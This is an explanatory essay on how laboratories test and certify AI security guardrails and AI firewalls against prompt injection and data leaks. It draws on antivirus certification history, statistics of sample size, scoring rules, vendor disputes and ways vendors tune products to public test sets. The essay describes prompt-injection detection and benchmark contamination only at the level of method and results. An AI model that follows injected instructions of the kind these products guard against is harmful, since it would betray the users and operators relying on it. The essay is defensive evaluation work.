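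In AMTSO's *Virus Bulletin VB100 2025 Test Series* (2025), Virus Bulletin claims only that certified products have "a good ability to detect these common threats" without too many false alarms. The test covers static detection, in which the product inspects files without anyone running them. It leaves out defences that watch what a program does or check a website's reputation. The certificate covers only the product edition that Virus Bulletin tested, not another company's product built on the same detection engine.

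An A+ grade in Virus Bulletin's VB100 test shows only that a product detected at least 99.5% of the samples in one test set. *VB100 FAQs* overstates this when it says that an A+ product "is expected to detect at least 99.5% of threats". On a test of 1,000 samples, a product with a true detection rate of 99.2% would get an A+ about 19% of the time.

### How often luck decides

The same calculation works for any threshold. Suppose a laboratory tests a guardrail on 100 independent attacks and requires a 95% detection rate, which allows up to five misses. The guardrail's true detection rate, meaning the share of all such attacks it would catch, is 93%, so it should fail. The chance of exactly *k* misses is C(100, *k*) × 0.07^*k* × 0.93^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attacks it misses. Adding up the chances for zero to five misses gives a 29% chance that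 the guardrail passes.

| True detection rate | Chance of passing with 100 attacks | Chance of passing with 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Close to 0% |
| 93% | 29% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 62% | 54% |
| 97% | 92% | Over 99% |

With 100 attacks, the laboratory certifies nearly a third of the products that fall two points short of the requirement and rejects 8% of those that exceed it by two points. Using 1,000 attacks almost eliminates both errors, but only if the attacks are independent. With 1,000 reworded versions of 50 originals, the error rates could be closer to those in the middle column.

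A laboratory that wants stronger evidence can require a score above the rate it intends to certify. To keep the chance of passing below 5% for a product whose true rate is 95% or less, it can allow at most one miss in 100 attacks, or 38 in 1,000. With that threshold, the 100-attack test would fail even a guardrail with a true rate of 99% in 26% of cases.

### Repeated attempts

Retrying helps weak products most. If *q* is the chance of passing once, the chance of passing at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For the guardrail with a true rate of 93%, three attempts on different sets of 100 attacks give a chance of 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%. The vendor can get this higher chance without improving the product, as long as it doesn't disclose the failures.

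Under Virus Bulletin's rules, a vendor can buy a private test but can't publish the result. It also can't hide the result of a public test or withdraw a product once data collection has started. Virus Bulletin's public record, *VB100 Certification*, includes failures as well as passes, and lists a failure from 28 July 2025 next to several passes from that day. A vendor can still use private tests to decide when to enter a public test, but if the attacks are new each time, a lucky private result won't help it in the public one.

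Regular testing makes luck matter less. Virus Bulletin tests each product every quarter and lets it keep its certificate after one failure if it passes the next test. Suppose a laboratory applied this rule to guardrails, with 100 new attacks each quarter and a 95% threshold. A certified guardrail with a true rate of 97% would have a 98% chance of keeping its certificate through the next four tests, while one with a true rate of 93% would have a 21% chance. If a single failure ended the certificate, those chances would be 71% and about 1%, so allowing one failure mostly protects good products but also lets some weak ones keep their certificates. These figures support Hawes's argument that a record of passes is worth much more than a single pass.

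### What zero misses show

A product that catches every attack in a test may still miss a substantial share of attacks in general. If its miss rate is *m*, its chance of catching all of *n* independent attacks is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The largest plausible miss rate can be taken as the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *m* the natural logarithm of 1 − *m* is about −*m*, so this miss rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

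A guardrail that misses none of 100 attacks may still miss about 3% of attacks of that kind. To lower that figure to 0.3%, the tester needs 1,000 attacks without a miss. Attackers can try repeatedly, and at a 3% miss rate, someone who sends 100 independent attacks has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

The rule of three also applies to false alarms, where test sets must be even larger because the acceptable rates are lower. A tool that flags none of 100 harmless requests could still have a false-positive rate of 3%, which many customers would not tolerate. Virus Bulletin makes this argument for its set of 100,000 clean files, which lets it reliably distinguish a product that flags 1% of harmless programs from one that flags 0.01%. In a test of only 100 files, the better product would probably raise no false alarms, and the worse one might not either.

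### Absolute, relative and graded results

The thresholds so far are absolute, meaning that every product has to reach the same fixed figure. This is the easiest rule for a buyer to write into a contract, and it gives vendors a definite target. But the standard becomes stricter or looser whenever the difficulty of the test changes. Suppose a laboratory requires a 90% detection rate, and its next round of attacks is hard enough to lower every guardrail's rate by eight percentage points. A product that used to catch 96% of attacks now catches 88% and loses its certificate, although it hasn't got any worse.

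A relative threshold avoids this by comparing each product with a reference product on the same attacks. If the reference drops from 88% to 80%, the product is still eight points ahead and still passes. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, bases most of its grades on such a comparison.

Testing both products on the same attacks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a guardrail catches 180 of 200 attacks and the reference catches 170, with 15 caught only by the guardrail and five only by the reference. If the products were equally good, those 20 attacks would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. If each product had faced its own 200 attacks, the same ten-attack gap would be much weaker evidence, because equally good products would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time.

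A product can pass a relative threshold simply because the reference is bad. If the reference catches only 40% of new attacks, a product that catches 45% can earn a certificate and still leave its customers badly exposed. The laboratory also has to keep the reference unchanged, which is difficult when a vendor runs it in the cloud. If the laboratory succeeds, newer products will beat the reference more easily every year.

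Graded results without a pass mark suit buyers who can decide what they need. A bank and a small shop can set different minimums, and a vendor that scores 96% still has a reason to improve. SecureIQLab, for example, publishes scores and gives partial credit in its AI firewall test. But buyers may read too much into small differences. Virus Bulletin advises against comparing products by their VB100 grades, because it doesn't test them on the same cases at the same time, and because a product with a weaker file scanner may stop malware by other means.

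Grades can also depend on assumptions that don't fit the buyer. In AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention & Response (EPR) Test 2021* (2022), products could reach one of three certification levels, which depended partly on the purchase price and the cost of false alarms for an imagined company with 5,000 computers over five years. A company with 50 computers might rank the same products differently. The test also had only 50 cases, so even a product that missed none could have had a true miss rate of about 6%.

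For guardrails, it seems best to set a fixed maximum for false positives and to publish detection rates with margins of error. A fixed maximum suits false positives because ordinary requests change slowly and a customer can judge how many false alarms its staff will tolerate. Attacks change quickly, so a fixed detection threshold soon means something different. The drawback is that a buyer who wanted a yes or a no has to judge whether the detection rates are good enough.

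### How long a pass stays valid

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, an accredited laboratory checks a product against defined security requirements, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates.

Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University, calls security certification documents snapshots of a product in the past. She explained in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, that the laboratory evaluates a defined product in a defined configuration against claims the vendor wrote. Buyers tend to take "certified" as a judgment of the whole product. They would do better to check the exact version, the configuration and what the evaluation left out.

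Bakhtina said that her team had matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smartcards, she said, about six in ten of those vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. *sec-certs* (2023) describes the method behind such figures, in which software collects the certificates and their documents, extracts the relevant details, and links the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database.

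The figure supports the snapshot argument, but it doesn't measure the rate at which certificates stop being accurate. Many of the vulnerabilities may already have been in the products when they were certified. The share also grows with the age of the certificates, since there has been more time to discover vulnerabilities in older products. And about four in ten of the matched vulnerabilities were not disclosed after certification. Some of those may be false matches or lie outside the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, but others could be flaws that it should have caught. *SoK* (2026) makes this last possibility plausible. It draws on its author's work at an accredited laboratory to sort evaluation failures into nine classes, and it describes a wide gap between products that conform on paper and products that are secure in use.

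Certificates differ greatly in how long they last. The Common Criteria certificate listed in sec-certs' *Kaspersky Endpoint Security for Windows (version 11.6.0.394 AES256)* runs from January 2022 to January 2027. Under version 1.4 of the VB100 method, an antivirus product lost its certificate once its last pass was 180 days old. Five years can be defensible for claims about the design of one fixed version, but it would be far too long for a detection rate because malware keeps changing.

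A guardrail's detection rate can go out of date in three ways. The vendor may update the product, which could improve it or break something. The customer may switch to another model, so that the guardrail has to stop attacks the old model would have refused. Or attackers may find new methods, even if the product and the model stay the same. Suppose a guardrail passes a 95% threshold by catching 96% of attacks of known kinds, but catches only 60% of a new kind. Its overall rate falls below 95% once the new kind makes up 3% of attacks, and below 90% once it makes up 17%.

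An expiry date only helps with gradual change. A laboratory could also require a new test after any major update to the product, and state on the certificate which models it used. Minor updates are harder to handle, because a cloud vendor may make them every week and no laboratory can repeat a full test that often. A short test on a few hundred new attacks would at least reveal a large drop in performance.

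Buyers should check the date of a product's last test, which a listing may not show. When the newest entries in Virus Bulletin's list of certified products were from 28 July 2025, the list still included a product whose status had last changed on 23 September 2024. That date may not be when the product last passed, so a buyer would have to open the test report to find out whether the result was three months old or ten.

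## Published methods, disputes and corrections

When a laboratory publishes its rules before a test, vendors can object to an unfair rule before anyone knows who would gain from changing it, and buyers can later compare the test with the published rules. SecureIQLab's plan for its AI firewall test, last revised on 4 March 2026, is detailed enough for a reader to follow the test from invitation to report.

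### SecureIQLab's test plan

SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including ones from Akamai, Cloudflare, F5, Google and Palo Alto Networks. Vendors could volunteer, but the schedule also allows the laboratory to buy the software itself, so a product may be tested even if its vendor declines an invitation.

| Planned date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Vendors join, or SecureIQLab obtains their products |
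| 1 May | SecureIQLab has installed the products, and vendors comment on the configuration |
| 18 May | Main test |
| 22 June | Vendor feedback, disputes and retests |
| 20 July | Publication |

SecureIQLab builds applications that use a language model and fills them with synthetic documents and personal data. It also plants canary values, which are unique strings that prove a leak if they turn up in an answer. Each product runs in its own environment on the vendor's recommended default settings, with all generally available protections for the tested areas turned on and no custom rules. A short trial then checks that traffic passes through the product and that it stops something obvious, such as a simple prompt injection. Without this check, a badly installed product could fail every scenario for reasons unrelated to its quality.

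The main test has 24 attack scenarios. Eight concern what users send to the model, thirteen concern what the model sends back, and three concern documents and databases from which the model retrieves information. Another eight scenarios use harmless requests, some of which mirror an attack. For example, one attack scenario uses an oversized prompt meant to exhaust computing resources, and a harmless scenario asks for a summary of a long document such as a contract. A tool that blocks all long inputs would stop the attack but also wrongly block the summary request.

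SecureIQLab runs each case several times and combines automated scripts with manual attacks. People can find weaknesses that a script would miss, but a tester who improvises may not try equally hard against every product. The plan refers to predefined test cases, although SecureIQLab (2026) also advertises a platform that generates and adapts scenarios with AI. The laboratory needs a record of which attacks were used against each product for the comparison to be fair.

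### What the score rewards

SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without a useful log entry, 25% for one that it only logs, and nothing if it does neither. Blocking is therefore worth 75 points and logging 25, whichever of the two the product also does. If *B* is the share of attacks blocked, *L* is the share logged, and all attacks have equal weight:

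score = 75*B* + 25*L*

| Product | Attacks blocked | Attacks logged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything silently | 100% | 0% | 75 |
| Blocks and logs 80%, misses the rest | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| Blocks 70%, logs everything | 70% | 100% | 77.5 |
| Only logs | 0% | 100% | 25 |

The product that stops every attack ranks third in this table. Its score of 75 would tie with that of a product that logs everything but stops only two-thirds of the attacks (75 × ⅔ + 25 = 75).

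SecureIQLab penalizes silent blocking deliberately. In its March announcement, it argued that a security team that gets no alert can't investigate the attack or connect it with other activity. That is a good reason to value logs, but if an attack would have sent customer records to a stranger, most companies would rather have it stopped silently than only receive an alert. If a laboratory publishes *B* and *L* separately, each buyer can choose how to weight them. The combined score alone doesn't allow this, since a 75 could belong to a product that blocks everything or to one that blocks two-thirds.

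The plan also omits the weights needed to compute the final score, saying only that SecureIQLab will weight results by risk and relevance to businesses. Suppose a product blocks and logs every attack except those in the three retrieval scenarios. With equal weights for the 24 scenarios, it scores 87.5, but if each retrieval scenario counts three times as much as the others, it scores 70. A laboratory that sets the weights after seeing the results could change the ranking, even without meaning to.

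The four-step scale applies only to threats, and the plan doesn't explain how the eight harmless scenarios affect the score. It also doesn't explain how the product is scored when the model refuses an attack without the product's help. AMTSO's draft guidelines give the product no credit in that case.

### AMTSO's standard and a wrong test number

SecureIQLab wrote the plan to comply with version 1.3 of AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard, which governs how a laboratory conducts a test. In the plan's attestation, the laboratory promises to announce the test on AMTSO's website, treat all products fairly and equally, and disclose its funding, any material conflict of interest and any known imbalance in the test's design. It may charge for participation, but it may not charge a vendor an additional fee for being a test subject.

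John Hawes, who defended the VB100 certificate in 2008 and is now AMTSO's chief operating officer, said in SecureIQLab's announcement of its cloud firewall results that the standard exists to show buyers whether a laboratory applied its method equally to every product. He said buyers should ask this first when scores vary widely. Buyers may take "AMTSO-compliant" to mean more than that. A laboratory could treat every product equally and disclose everything, yet use attacks that are too easy or that few real attackers would try. SecureIQLab also signed the attestation before the test began, so it is a promise about the test and can't be evidence of how it went.

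The attestation carries the wrong test number, AMTSO-LS1-TP158. The AI firewall test is TP193 in AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), and SecureIQLab used that number in its press release. SecureIQLab's *Independent validation. The layer your stack is missing* (2026) confirms that TP158 belongs to the laboratory's cloud firewall test. Most likely, someone copied the attestation from the earlier plan and forgot to change the number.

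The appendix contains a similar slip. The plan follows the 2025 edition of a list of AI security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. In that edition, the third risk is supply-chain compromise and the fourth is poisoning, but the appendix files one scenario under "LLM03: Training Data Poisoning".

Neither mistake changes a score, but a reader who looks up the wrong test number will find the record of a different test, and the attestation is the document that commits the laboratory to its promises. A version 1.1 with a line in the plan's revision table would correct both.

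### Funding and commissioned tests

SecureIQLab pays for the AI firewall test but sells marketing rights. Under its copyright terms, nobody may use the report or the laboratory's name in marketing without written consent. The laboratory also plans to put public versions of the reports on its website. Buyers can read these to see how the unsuccessful products did, since advertisements will mostly feature the winners.

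SecureIQLab has also tested a guardrail at a vendor's request. F5, which makes one of the 18 products considered for the comparison, says it "engaged" the laboratory to test F5 AI Guardrails on 19,679 attacks. According to F5's *AI security with evidence*, the product was 99.3% effective against direct prompt injection, 99.0% against leaks of sensitive data and 98.7% against "excessive agency", in which an AI system takes actions it shouldn't.

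F5 also published a useful baseline, in which the model alone identified only 13% of the attacks as adversarial. This suggests that most of the protection came from the guardrail, although a model can fail to identify an attack and still not carry it out. Under the validity rule in AMTSO's draft, the relevant figure would be the share of attacks that caused harm with the guardrail off.

This assignment is hard to reconcile with SecureIQLab's general statement that its tests are "non-commissioned and funded entirely by SecureIQLab", though that may be accurate for the comparative tests it was promoting there. If F5 paid for its own test, SecureIQLab should disclose this in the comparative report, because it would be ranking a customer against its rivals. An earlier assignment doesn't make the comparison wrong. But F5 could probably have kept a poor result private, so its published scores deserve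 less weight than the same scores from a test whose results the laboratory had committed to publishing.

### Opt-outs and disputes

A vendor can ask to leave the comparative test on three grounds: the product is out of scope, it isn't generally available, or publication wouldn't serve the public interest. SecureIQLab decides whether the ground applies. A bad score is not one of the grounds, but the public-interest ground is vague enough that a vendor might try to use it to withdraw because of a bad score. Vendors can also make requests until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their preliminary results.

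Under the plan, SecureIQLab lists a vendor that leaves before the configuration phase is complete as "Participant, not tested", and one that leaves after testing as "Tested, not published". These labels are a good safeguard because readers can count the missing results and ask the vendor about them. They would be more useful if they included the reason, since "Tested, not published" could mean that the product did badly or that it turned out to be a beta version.

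Vendors that do not withdraw receive a detailed scorecard and have two weeks to dispute it with evidence. SecureIQLab does limited retesting, and only for configuration errors it has confirmed. It promises to apply any scoring change to all vendors, and it makes the final decision. The dispute phase is scheduled to begin four weeks before publication, so if vendors use their full two weeks, SecureIQLab has about two weeks to check the evidence and rerun tests for up to 18 products.

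Even a fair dispute process tends to push scores up, because vendors have no reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose a guardrail stops 930 of 1,000 attacks. The tester wrongly records 20 of the stopped attacks as misses and 20 of the misses as stopped, so the errors cancel out and the score is 93.0%. The vendor finds the 20 mistakes that lowered its score, the tester accepts all of them, and the score rises to 95.0%. Every correction was justified, but the new score is less accurate than the old one. To avoid this, the tester can check a random sample of the attacks it recorded as stopped, or ask a second person to review both kinds of result.

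Under the plan, SecureIQLab will also not modify results after it publishes the final reports. This rule protects the laboratory from vendors that would otherwise argue about their scores for months. But it has no exception for mistakes, and buyers and outside researchers can't point out a mistake until they have seen the report. A better rule would end negotiations at publication but allow corrections of proven errors.

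### The missing results

AMTSO lists 20 July 2026 as the publication date for SecureIQLab's comparative AI firewall test of 18 products, and SecureIQLab aimed to have results for Black Hat USA, a security conference held each August. No results appear to have come out by 7 October 2026. The test plan allows the dates to move if vendors aren't available, if they need time to fix problems, or if the laboratory has to delay disclosing a vulnerability, so the delay isn't evidence that anything went wrong.

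SecureIQLab's test of web-application firewalls has a small AI section, in which most products had a perfect score for prompt injection. The test included only 35 harmless AI requests, which SecureIQLab scored separately from the 1,452 ordinary ones. A product that flagged none of the 35 could still have a false-positive rate of about 8% on such requests. The report doesn't count the AI security results towards the main security score, so a product's overall position doesn't reflect how well it protects a language model.

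### Publishing only the passes

Some laboratories publish only successful results. AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026) tested products against a technique in which attackers run malicious code inside another program's memory. To be certified, a product had to prevent or detect at least two-thirds of the scenarios without a false positive. AV-Comparatives published reports only for the products that passed. It described participation as broad and the number of certified products as very limited, but it did not say how many participants there were.

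The total number of products tested matters because four certificates could mean four of five products or four of twenty. Suppose a different laboratory certifies guardrails that stop at least 92% of 200 independent attacks. Twenty guardrails enter, each with a true detection rate of 90%. Each has a 21% chance of passing by luck, so about four will pass, with an average score of 92.9%. A buyer who sees only those four reports will wrongly conclude that these products are better than the rest. If only five had entered, the chance that four or more would pass by luck would be below 1%, and the buyer could be fairly confident that at least some of them had true detection rates above 90%.

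The number of entrants also affects how a buyer should judge a product without a certificate. If four of the 30 products on a market have certificates, 26 do not. If 20 products entered, 16 of those 26 failed, or 62%. If five entered, only one failed and the other 25 never took the test.

One argument for keeping failures private is that vendors are more likely to enter a hard test if they don't fear embarrassment. AV-Comparatives gives unsuccessful vendors detailed feedback so that they can improve their products "without public exposure". A laboratory could keep this advantage and still publish the number of entrants and the failed scores without names. Failed scores around 40% would show that the certified products are clearly better, while scores just below the threshold would make the certificate much less informative.

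AV-Comparatives will also offer an optional private test in 2027, using the same cases as in 2026, before the next public certification in 2028. This should help vendors find and fix weaknesses, but if the 2028 test reuses some of those cases, vendors will have been able to practise on them.

### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued the security testing laboratory NSS Labs in federal court in Delaware to stop it from publishing a comparison that included Falcon, CrowdStrike's product for protecting companies' computers against attacks. CrowdStrike had hired NSS Labs for private tests, objected to how the laboratory carried them out, and declined to take part in the public comparison. NSS Labs included Falcon anyway, after obtaining access through a reseller, according to CrowdStrike's complaint. The judge refused to stop publication on 13 February, and NSS Labs published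 its results the next day, giving Falcon a "Caution" rating.

The companies settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS Labs retracted the Falcon result in a statement issued with the settlement. It said that the test was incomplete, that it had not properly configured Falcon with prevention turned on, and that the results were inaccurate and did not meet its publication standards.

The retraction is strong evidence that the published rating was unreliable, because a laboratory has little reason to invent such a failure. But NSS Labs made the statement as part of a negotiated settlement, and no court decided how well Falcon would have done in a proper test. The judge in 2017 ruled only on whether to block publication. The correction came 27 months after the report, too late for any company that had already used the rating to choose a product.

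Under SecureIQLab's plan, vendors can comment on the configuration more than two weeks before the main test, which is a safeguard against this kind of mistake. It works only if the vendor cooperates. A vendor that expects a poor result could withhold its comments and complain about the configuration later, so a laboratory should record when it asked and what the vendor answered.

In 2018 NSS Labs itself sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under antitrust law, claiming that vendors were using AMTSO's standard to shut out laboratories that didn't follow it. It dropped the case in 2019, before any trial, so the claim remained unproven. AMTSO's arrangement does have a weakness, however, because vendors help write the rules for the laboratories that test them. NSS Labs closed in 2020, and the laboratory that announced its AI testing programme in 2026 uses the same name.

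### Correcting a published result

A sound correction starts by identifying the exact version of the test set, because nobody can correct a score without knowing which cases produced it. Suppose a laboratory certifies guardrails that catch at least 95% of the 1,000 attacks in version 1.0 of a test set. Product A catches 946 (94.6%) and fails. After publication, a researcher shows that 20 of the attacks can't do harm. The laboratory confirms this by running them without a guardrail, removes them and calls the new set version 1.1.

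Product A had missed 15 of those 20 cases and caught five. Removing them leaves it with 941 catches in 980 cases, or 96.0%, so the unchanged product now passes.

The same cases may also have helped other products. Product B, for example, flags every text that contains a familiar attack phrase, including the 20 harmless ones.

| Product | Score on version 1.0 | Invalid cases counted as caught | Score on version 1.1 |
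|---|---|---|---|
| A | 946 of 1,000 (94.6%), fails | 5 of 20 | 941 of 980 (96.0%), passes |
| B | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%), passes | 20 of 20 | 930 of 980 (94.9%), fails |

When a laboratory removes invalid cases from a test set, a product's score rises if it caught a smaller share of those cases than of the whole set, and falls if it caught a larger share. Vendors therefore have an incentive to report invalid cases when the removal would raise their scores, and to keep quiet when it would lower them. The laboratory has to rescore every product, whether or not its vendor complained.

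Product B is now one case short of the 931 it needs. The laboratory could withdraw the product's certificate at once, or leave it in place until the next scheduled test with a note about the corrected score. Either policy is defensible if the laboratory chose it before the error was discovered. If it decides afterwards, it will have difficulty showing that it isn't favouring a vendor.

The correction also depends on why a case is invalid. If the 20 texts are failed attacks, the laboratory can leave them out. If they are harmless texts mislabelled as attacks, they belong among the harmless cases, and flagging them was an error. Suppose the test also had 1,000 harmless cases, of which each product wrongly flagged five. With the 20 texts added, Product A has 10 false positives in 1,020 cases, or just under 1.0%, and Product B has 25, or 2.5%. If the limit were 1%, Product B would now fail on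 both counts.

The laboratory can do all of this from its records if it has kept every product's result on every case. If it has kept only totals, it has to repeat the test, and vendors may have updated their products by then. Replacing the 20 cases rather than just removing them raises the same problem, because every product has to be tested on the new cases, preferably in the version originally tested. Removal is usually the better correction, and replacements can wait for the next round.

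Version numbers also help readers avoid comparing scores that aren't comparable. SecureIQLab reported an average security score of 86.80% in version 5.0 of its web-application firewall test, up from 74.51% in version 4.0, and presented this in its announcement as a rise of 12.3 percentage points in a year. In the same announcement, it noted that the two rounds covered different groups of vendors. Version 5.0 also added new areas of testing. The average may have risen because products improved, because stronger products took part or because the test changed, and the two averages can't show how much each contributed. Comparing only the products that took part in both rounds, on cases common to both versions, would better show how much the products improved.

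Finally, the laboratory has to put the correction where readers will see it. In the example, it could publish a notice explaining that version 1.1 removed 20 attacks that did no harm without a guardrail, that Product A rose from 94.6% to 96.0% and now passes, and that Product B fell from 95.0% to 94.9% and no longer passes. The dated notice should appear at the top of the report and next to both products in the list of certificates. The original report should stay available so that readers can check what changed.

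Advertisements need correcting too, because buyers may read a post like the one from Palo Alto Networks (2026) about the cloud firewall test without opening the report. A laboratory that sells marketing rights can require in the licence that vendors replace a corrected score by a fixed date.

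## How a vendor can tune a product to a public test set

A vendor tunes a product to a test set when it makes a change, deliberate or not, that raises the score on that set by more than it raises performance on new cases of the same kind. Machine-learning researchers call the result overfitting. One change can be partly tuning and partly real improvement:

tuning effect = rise in the public score − rise in the detection rate on new cases

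Suppose a vendor adds 2,000 attacks to its filter's training data. The filter's detection rate rises from 80% to 92% on a public test set, and from 80% to 87% on new attacks of the same kind. Users get seven points of better protection, and the other five points of the gain on the public set come from tuning to that set. Without tuning, both rates would rise equally, apart from chance.

Nobody can test a filter on every possible new attack, so a tester has to estimate the tuning effect from a fresh sample, and other causes then get mixed in. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop from an old test set to a new one into three parts. For a detection rate, they are:

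- the adaptivity gap, which is the score on the old set minus the true rate on cases of the old kind
- the distribution gap, which is the true rate on cases of the old kind minus the true rate on cases of the new kind
- sampling error in the new set

The public-unseen gap is the sum of these three components. A 25-point gap could consist of 15 points from adaptivity, nine from harder new attacks, and one from bad luck. Only the adaptivity gap can come from tuning, and part of it may instead come from good luck the product had on the old set.

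### Contamination and cheating

Contamination means that a product's training data includes test cases. It can happen by accident and is one cause of tuning, but the two are different because a product can train on a test case and learn nothing useful from it.

A vendor can also cheat by making its product recognise the test. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin stripped the Chinese vendor Tencent of its rankings because its antivirus products contained optimisations aimed at AV-TEST's speed test. According to iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, the products performed much worse once the test tools were renamed. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) reported that Virus Bulletin said the optimisations gave normal users "minimal benefit".

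A few days earlier, the same laboratories had accused another Chinese vendor, Qihoo 360, of submitting a product that differed from the one its customers received. iTnews' *Chinese security vendor caught cheating in AV test* reports the laboratories' claim that Qihoo had switched off its own detection engine and left only one licensed from Bitdefender running. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo denied supplying a different version and stopped taking part in the three laboratories' tests.

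A tuned filter works the same way in the laboratory and at the customer's office. Renaming the tools or buying the product anonymously would therefore expose a vendor that cheats as Tencent or Qihoo allegedly did, but only new test cases would lower a tuned filter's score.

### Two thought experiments

A product could store every attack in a public test set and block only exact matches. It would score 100% on that set and raise almost no false alarms. If real attackers copied all their prompts word for word from the set, the product would stop every real attack, and its score would not overstate its protection. But it would still catch no attacks of the same type that were worded differently.

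Whether this product is tuned depends on what counts as "new cases of the same kind". For a buyer, these should be the attacks that customers will face while they rely on the result. By that standard, the product isn't tuned as long as attackers keep copying prompts. If a fifth of them start to reword their prompts, protection falls to 80% while the public score stays at 100%, and tuning accounts for the difference. Attackers would probably start rewording quickly, because they notice when a prompt stops working.

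A vendor can also tune to a test set without ever looking at it, by training its filter on web text that happens to include the set. If the filter does better on those cases than on new ones as a result, the score is inflated, and the definition counts this as tuning even though the vendor has done nothing dishonest. The right response is to correct the score without accusing the vendor.

This second case is probably common. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product for language models, warns that well-known prompt-injection datasets "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of modern detectors. Few outsiders can inspect that data, so the warning is an inference from how widely the datasets circulate. It applies to nearly all competing detectors, so the overlap could inflate all their scores without changing the ranking much.

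Training on test attacks doesn't always help a detector catch them. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, searched the training data of PIGuard, an open prompt-injection detector, for the 62 attacks in a collection called InjecAgent. The data contained 53 of them, but only as short, separate prompts. When Liu hid the attacks in records that an agent's tools return, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Because only nine attacks were missing from the training data, the comparison could hide a modest benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

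### Training on the cases or close copies

The most direct way to tune a filter to a public test set is to add the test cases to its training data with the correct labels. Training then adjusts the filter until it gives the right answer on them. The filter may learn what makes a case an attack or only how the test cases are worded.

A vendor that deletes exact copies of the test cases from its training data can still train on near copies. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists two ways this happens: a search for matching text misses a paraphrase, and a dataset derived from the benchmark includes the cases in another form.

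Translation has the same effect, as one developer's audit of its own product shows. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their guardrail's training data with its test sets and found overlaps of at least 27.1% for Russian prompt injection, 21.3% for a set of English prompts called Aegis-2.0, and 10.0% for another set of attacks. The English prompt-injection set showed little overlap, but it contains the same 4,417 attacks as the Russian one. The search compared only texts in the same language, so it would have missed a Russian copy of an English test case.

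The measured overlap alone does not explain the high Russian score. The guardrail missed four of the 4,417 attacks. About 1,200 of the attacks (27.1%) overlap with the training data, and even if all four misses were among the other 3,220, the detection rate there would still be 99.9%. But 27.1% is a minimum, and the remaining attacks come from the same source, so they may resemble the training data more closely than they appear to.

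PIGuard shows how a vendor can benefit from knowing the form of a test. Liu found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a public set of documents with hidden instructions, in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard also had the best BIPIA result of the fifteen detectors Liu tested, although it caught very few attacks in another benchmark's tool outputs. Liu scored the detectors on attacks that BIPIA's makers had set aside for testing, so PIGuard may have done well without memorising the attacks, by learning what a BIPIA document looks like and where the instructions usually sit. Liu mentions a 2025 comparison of nine guardrails that relied on BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects hidden instructions effectively.

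A developer can train on test cases without intending to mislead anyone. It may collect all the labelled attacks it can find, because more examples usually make a better filter.

### Setting the operating point on the test set

A vendor can also leave the filter unchanged and use the test set to choose the cut-off, the suspicion score above which a text is flagged. Suppose the rules allow a false-positive rate of 1% and the test set has 100 harmless cases. To catch as many attacks as possible, the vendor picks the lowest cut-off that flags only one of the 100, which is the second-highest score among them. A new harmless text is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the old ones, so it has a 2 in 101 chance of landing in the top two and being flagged. Customers should therefore expect a false-positive rate of about 2%, even though the vendor can truthfully report 1%.

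With 1,000 harmless cases, the vendor can flag ten, and the expected rate on new harmless texts is 11 in 1,001, or about 1.1%. A large test set nearly removes the problem, provided the customer's harmless texts resemble those in the set.

Liu ran the detector ProtectAI v2 at its default cut-off, and it flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. On harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, it flagged 30.1% and 66.9%. A vendor that had tested this cut-off only on web pages and emails would have thought it rarely caused false alarms.

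Researchers who compare detectors openly tune them to the test data. Liu chose each detector's cut-off on the same harmless cases used to score it, and noted that this favours the detectors because a company would have to choose the cut-off in advance. Because Liu did this for every detector, the comparison between them is less distorted than the absolute rates. A vendor with no separate data for calibration can make the same mistake in good faith, but it is hard to excuse a vendor that knows about the problem and advertises the figure anyway.

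### Releasing the best of many versions

A vendor that tries many versions of its product and releases the one with the best score will, on average, release one that was lucky. Consider a test set of 1,000 attacks and versions that all have a true detection rate of 90%. The standard error of a single score is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

Now the vendor tries 100 versions whose errors are independent. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one version scores less than *z* standard errors above its true rate, the chance that all 100 do is Φ(*z*)^100. This chance is one half at *z* = 2.46, so the median best score is 2.46 standard errors above the true rate. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard errors, which is about 2.4 points when one standard error is 0.95 points. The vendor can therefore expect to advertise 92.4% for a product that catches 90%.

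| Equally good versions tried | Expected excess with 1,000 attacks | Expected excess with 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

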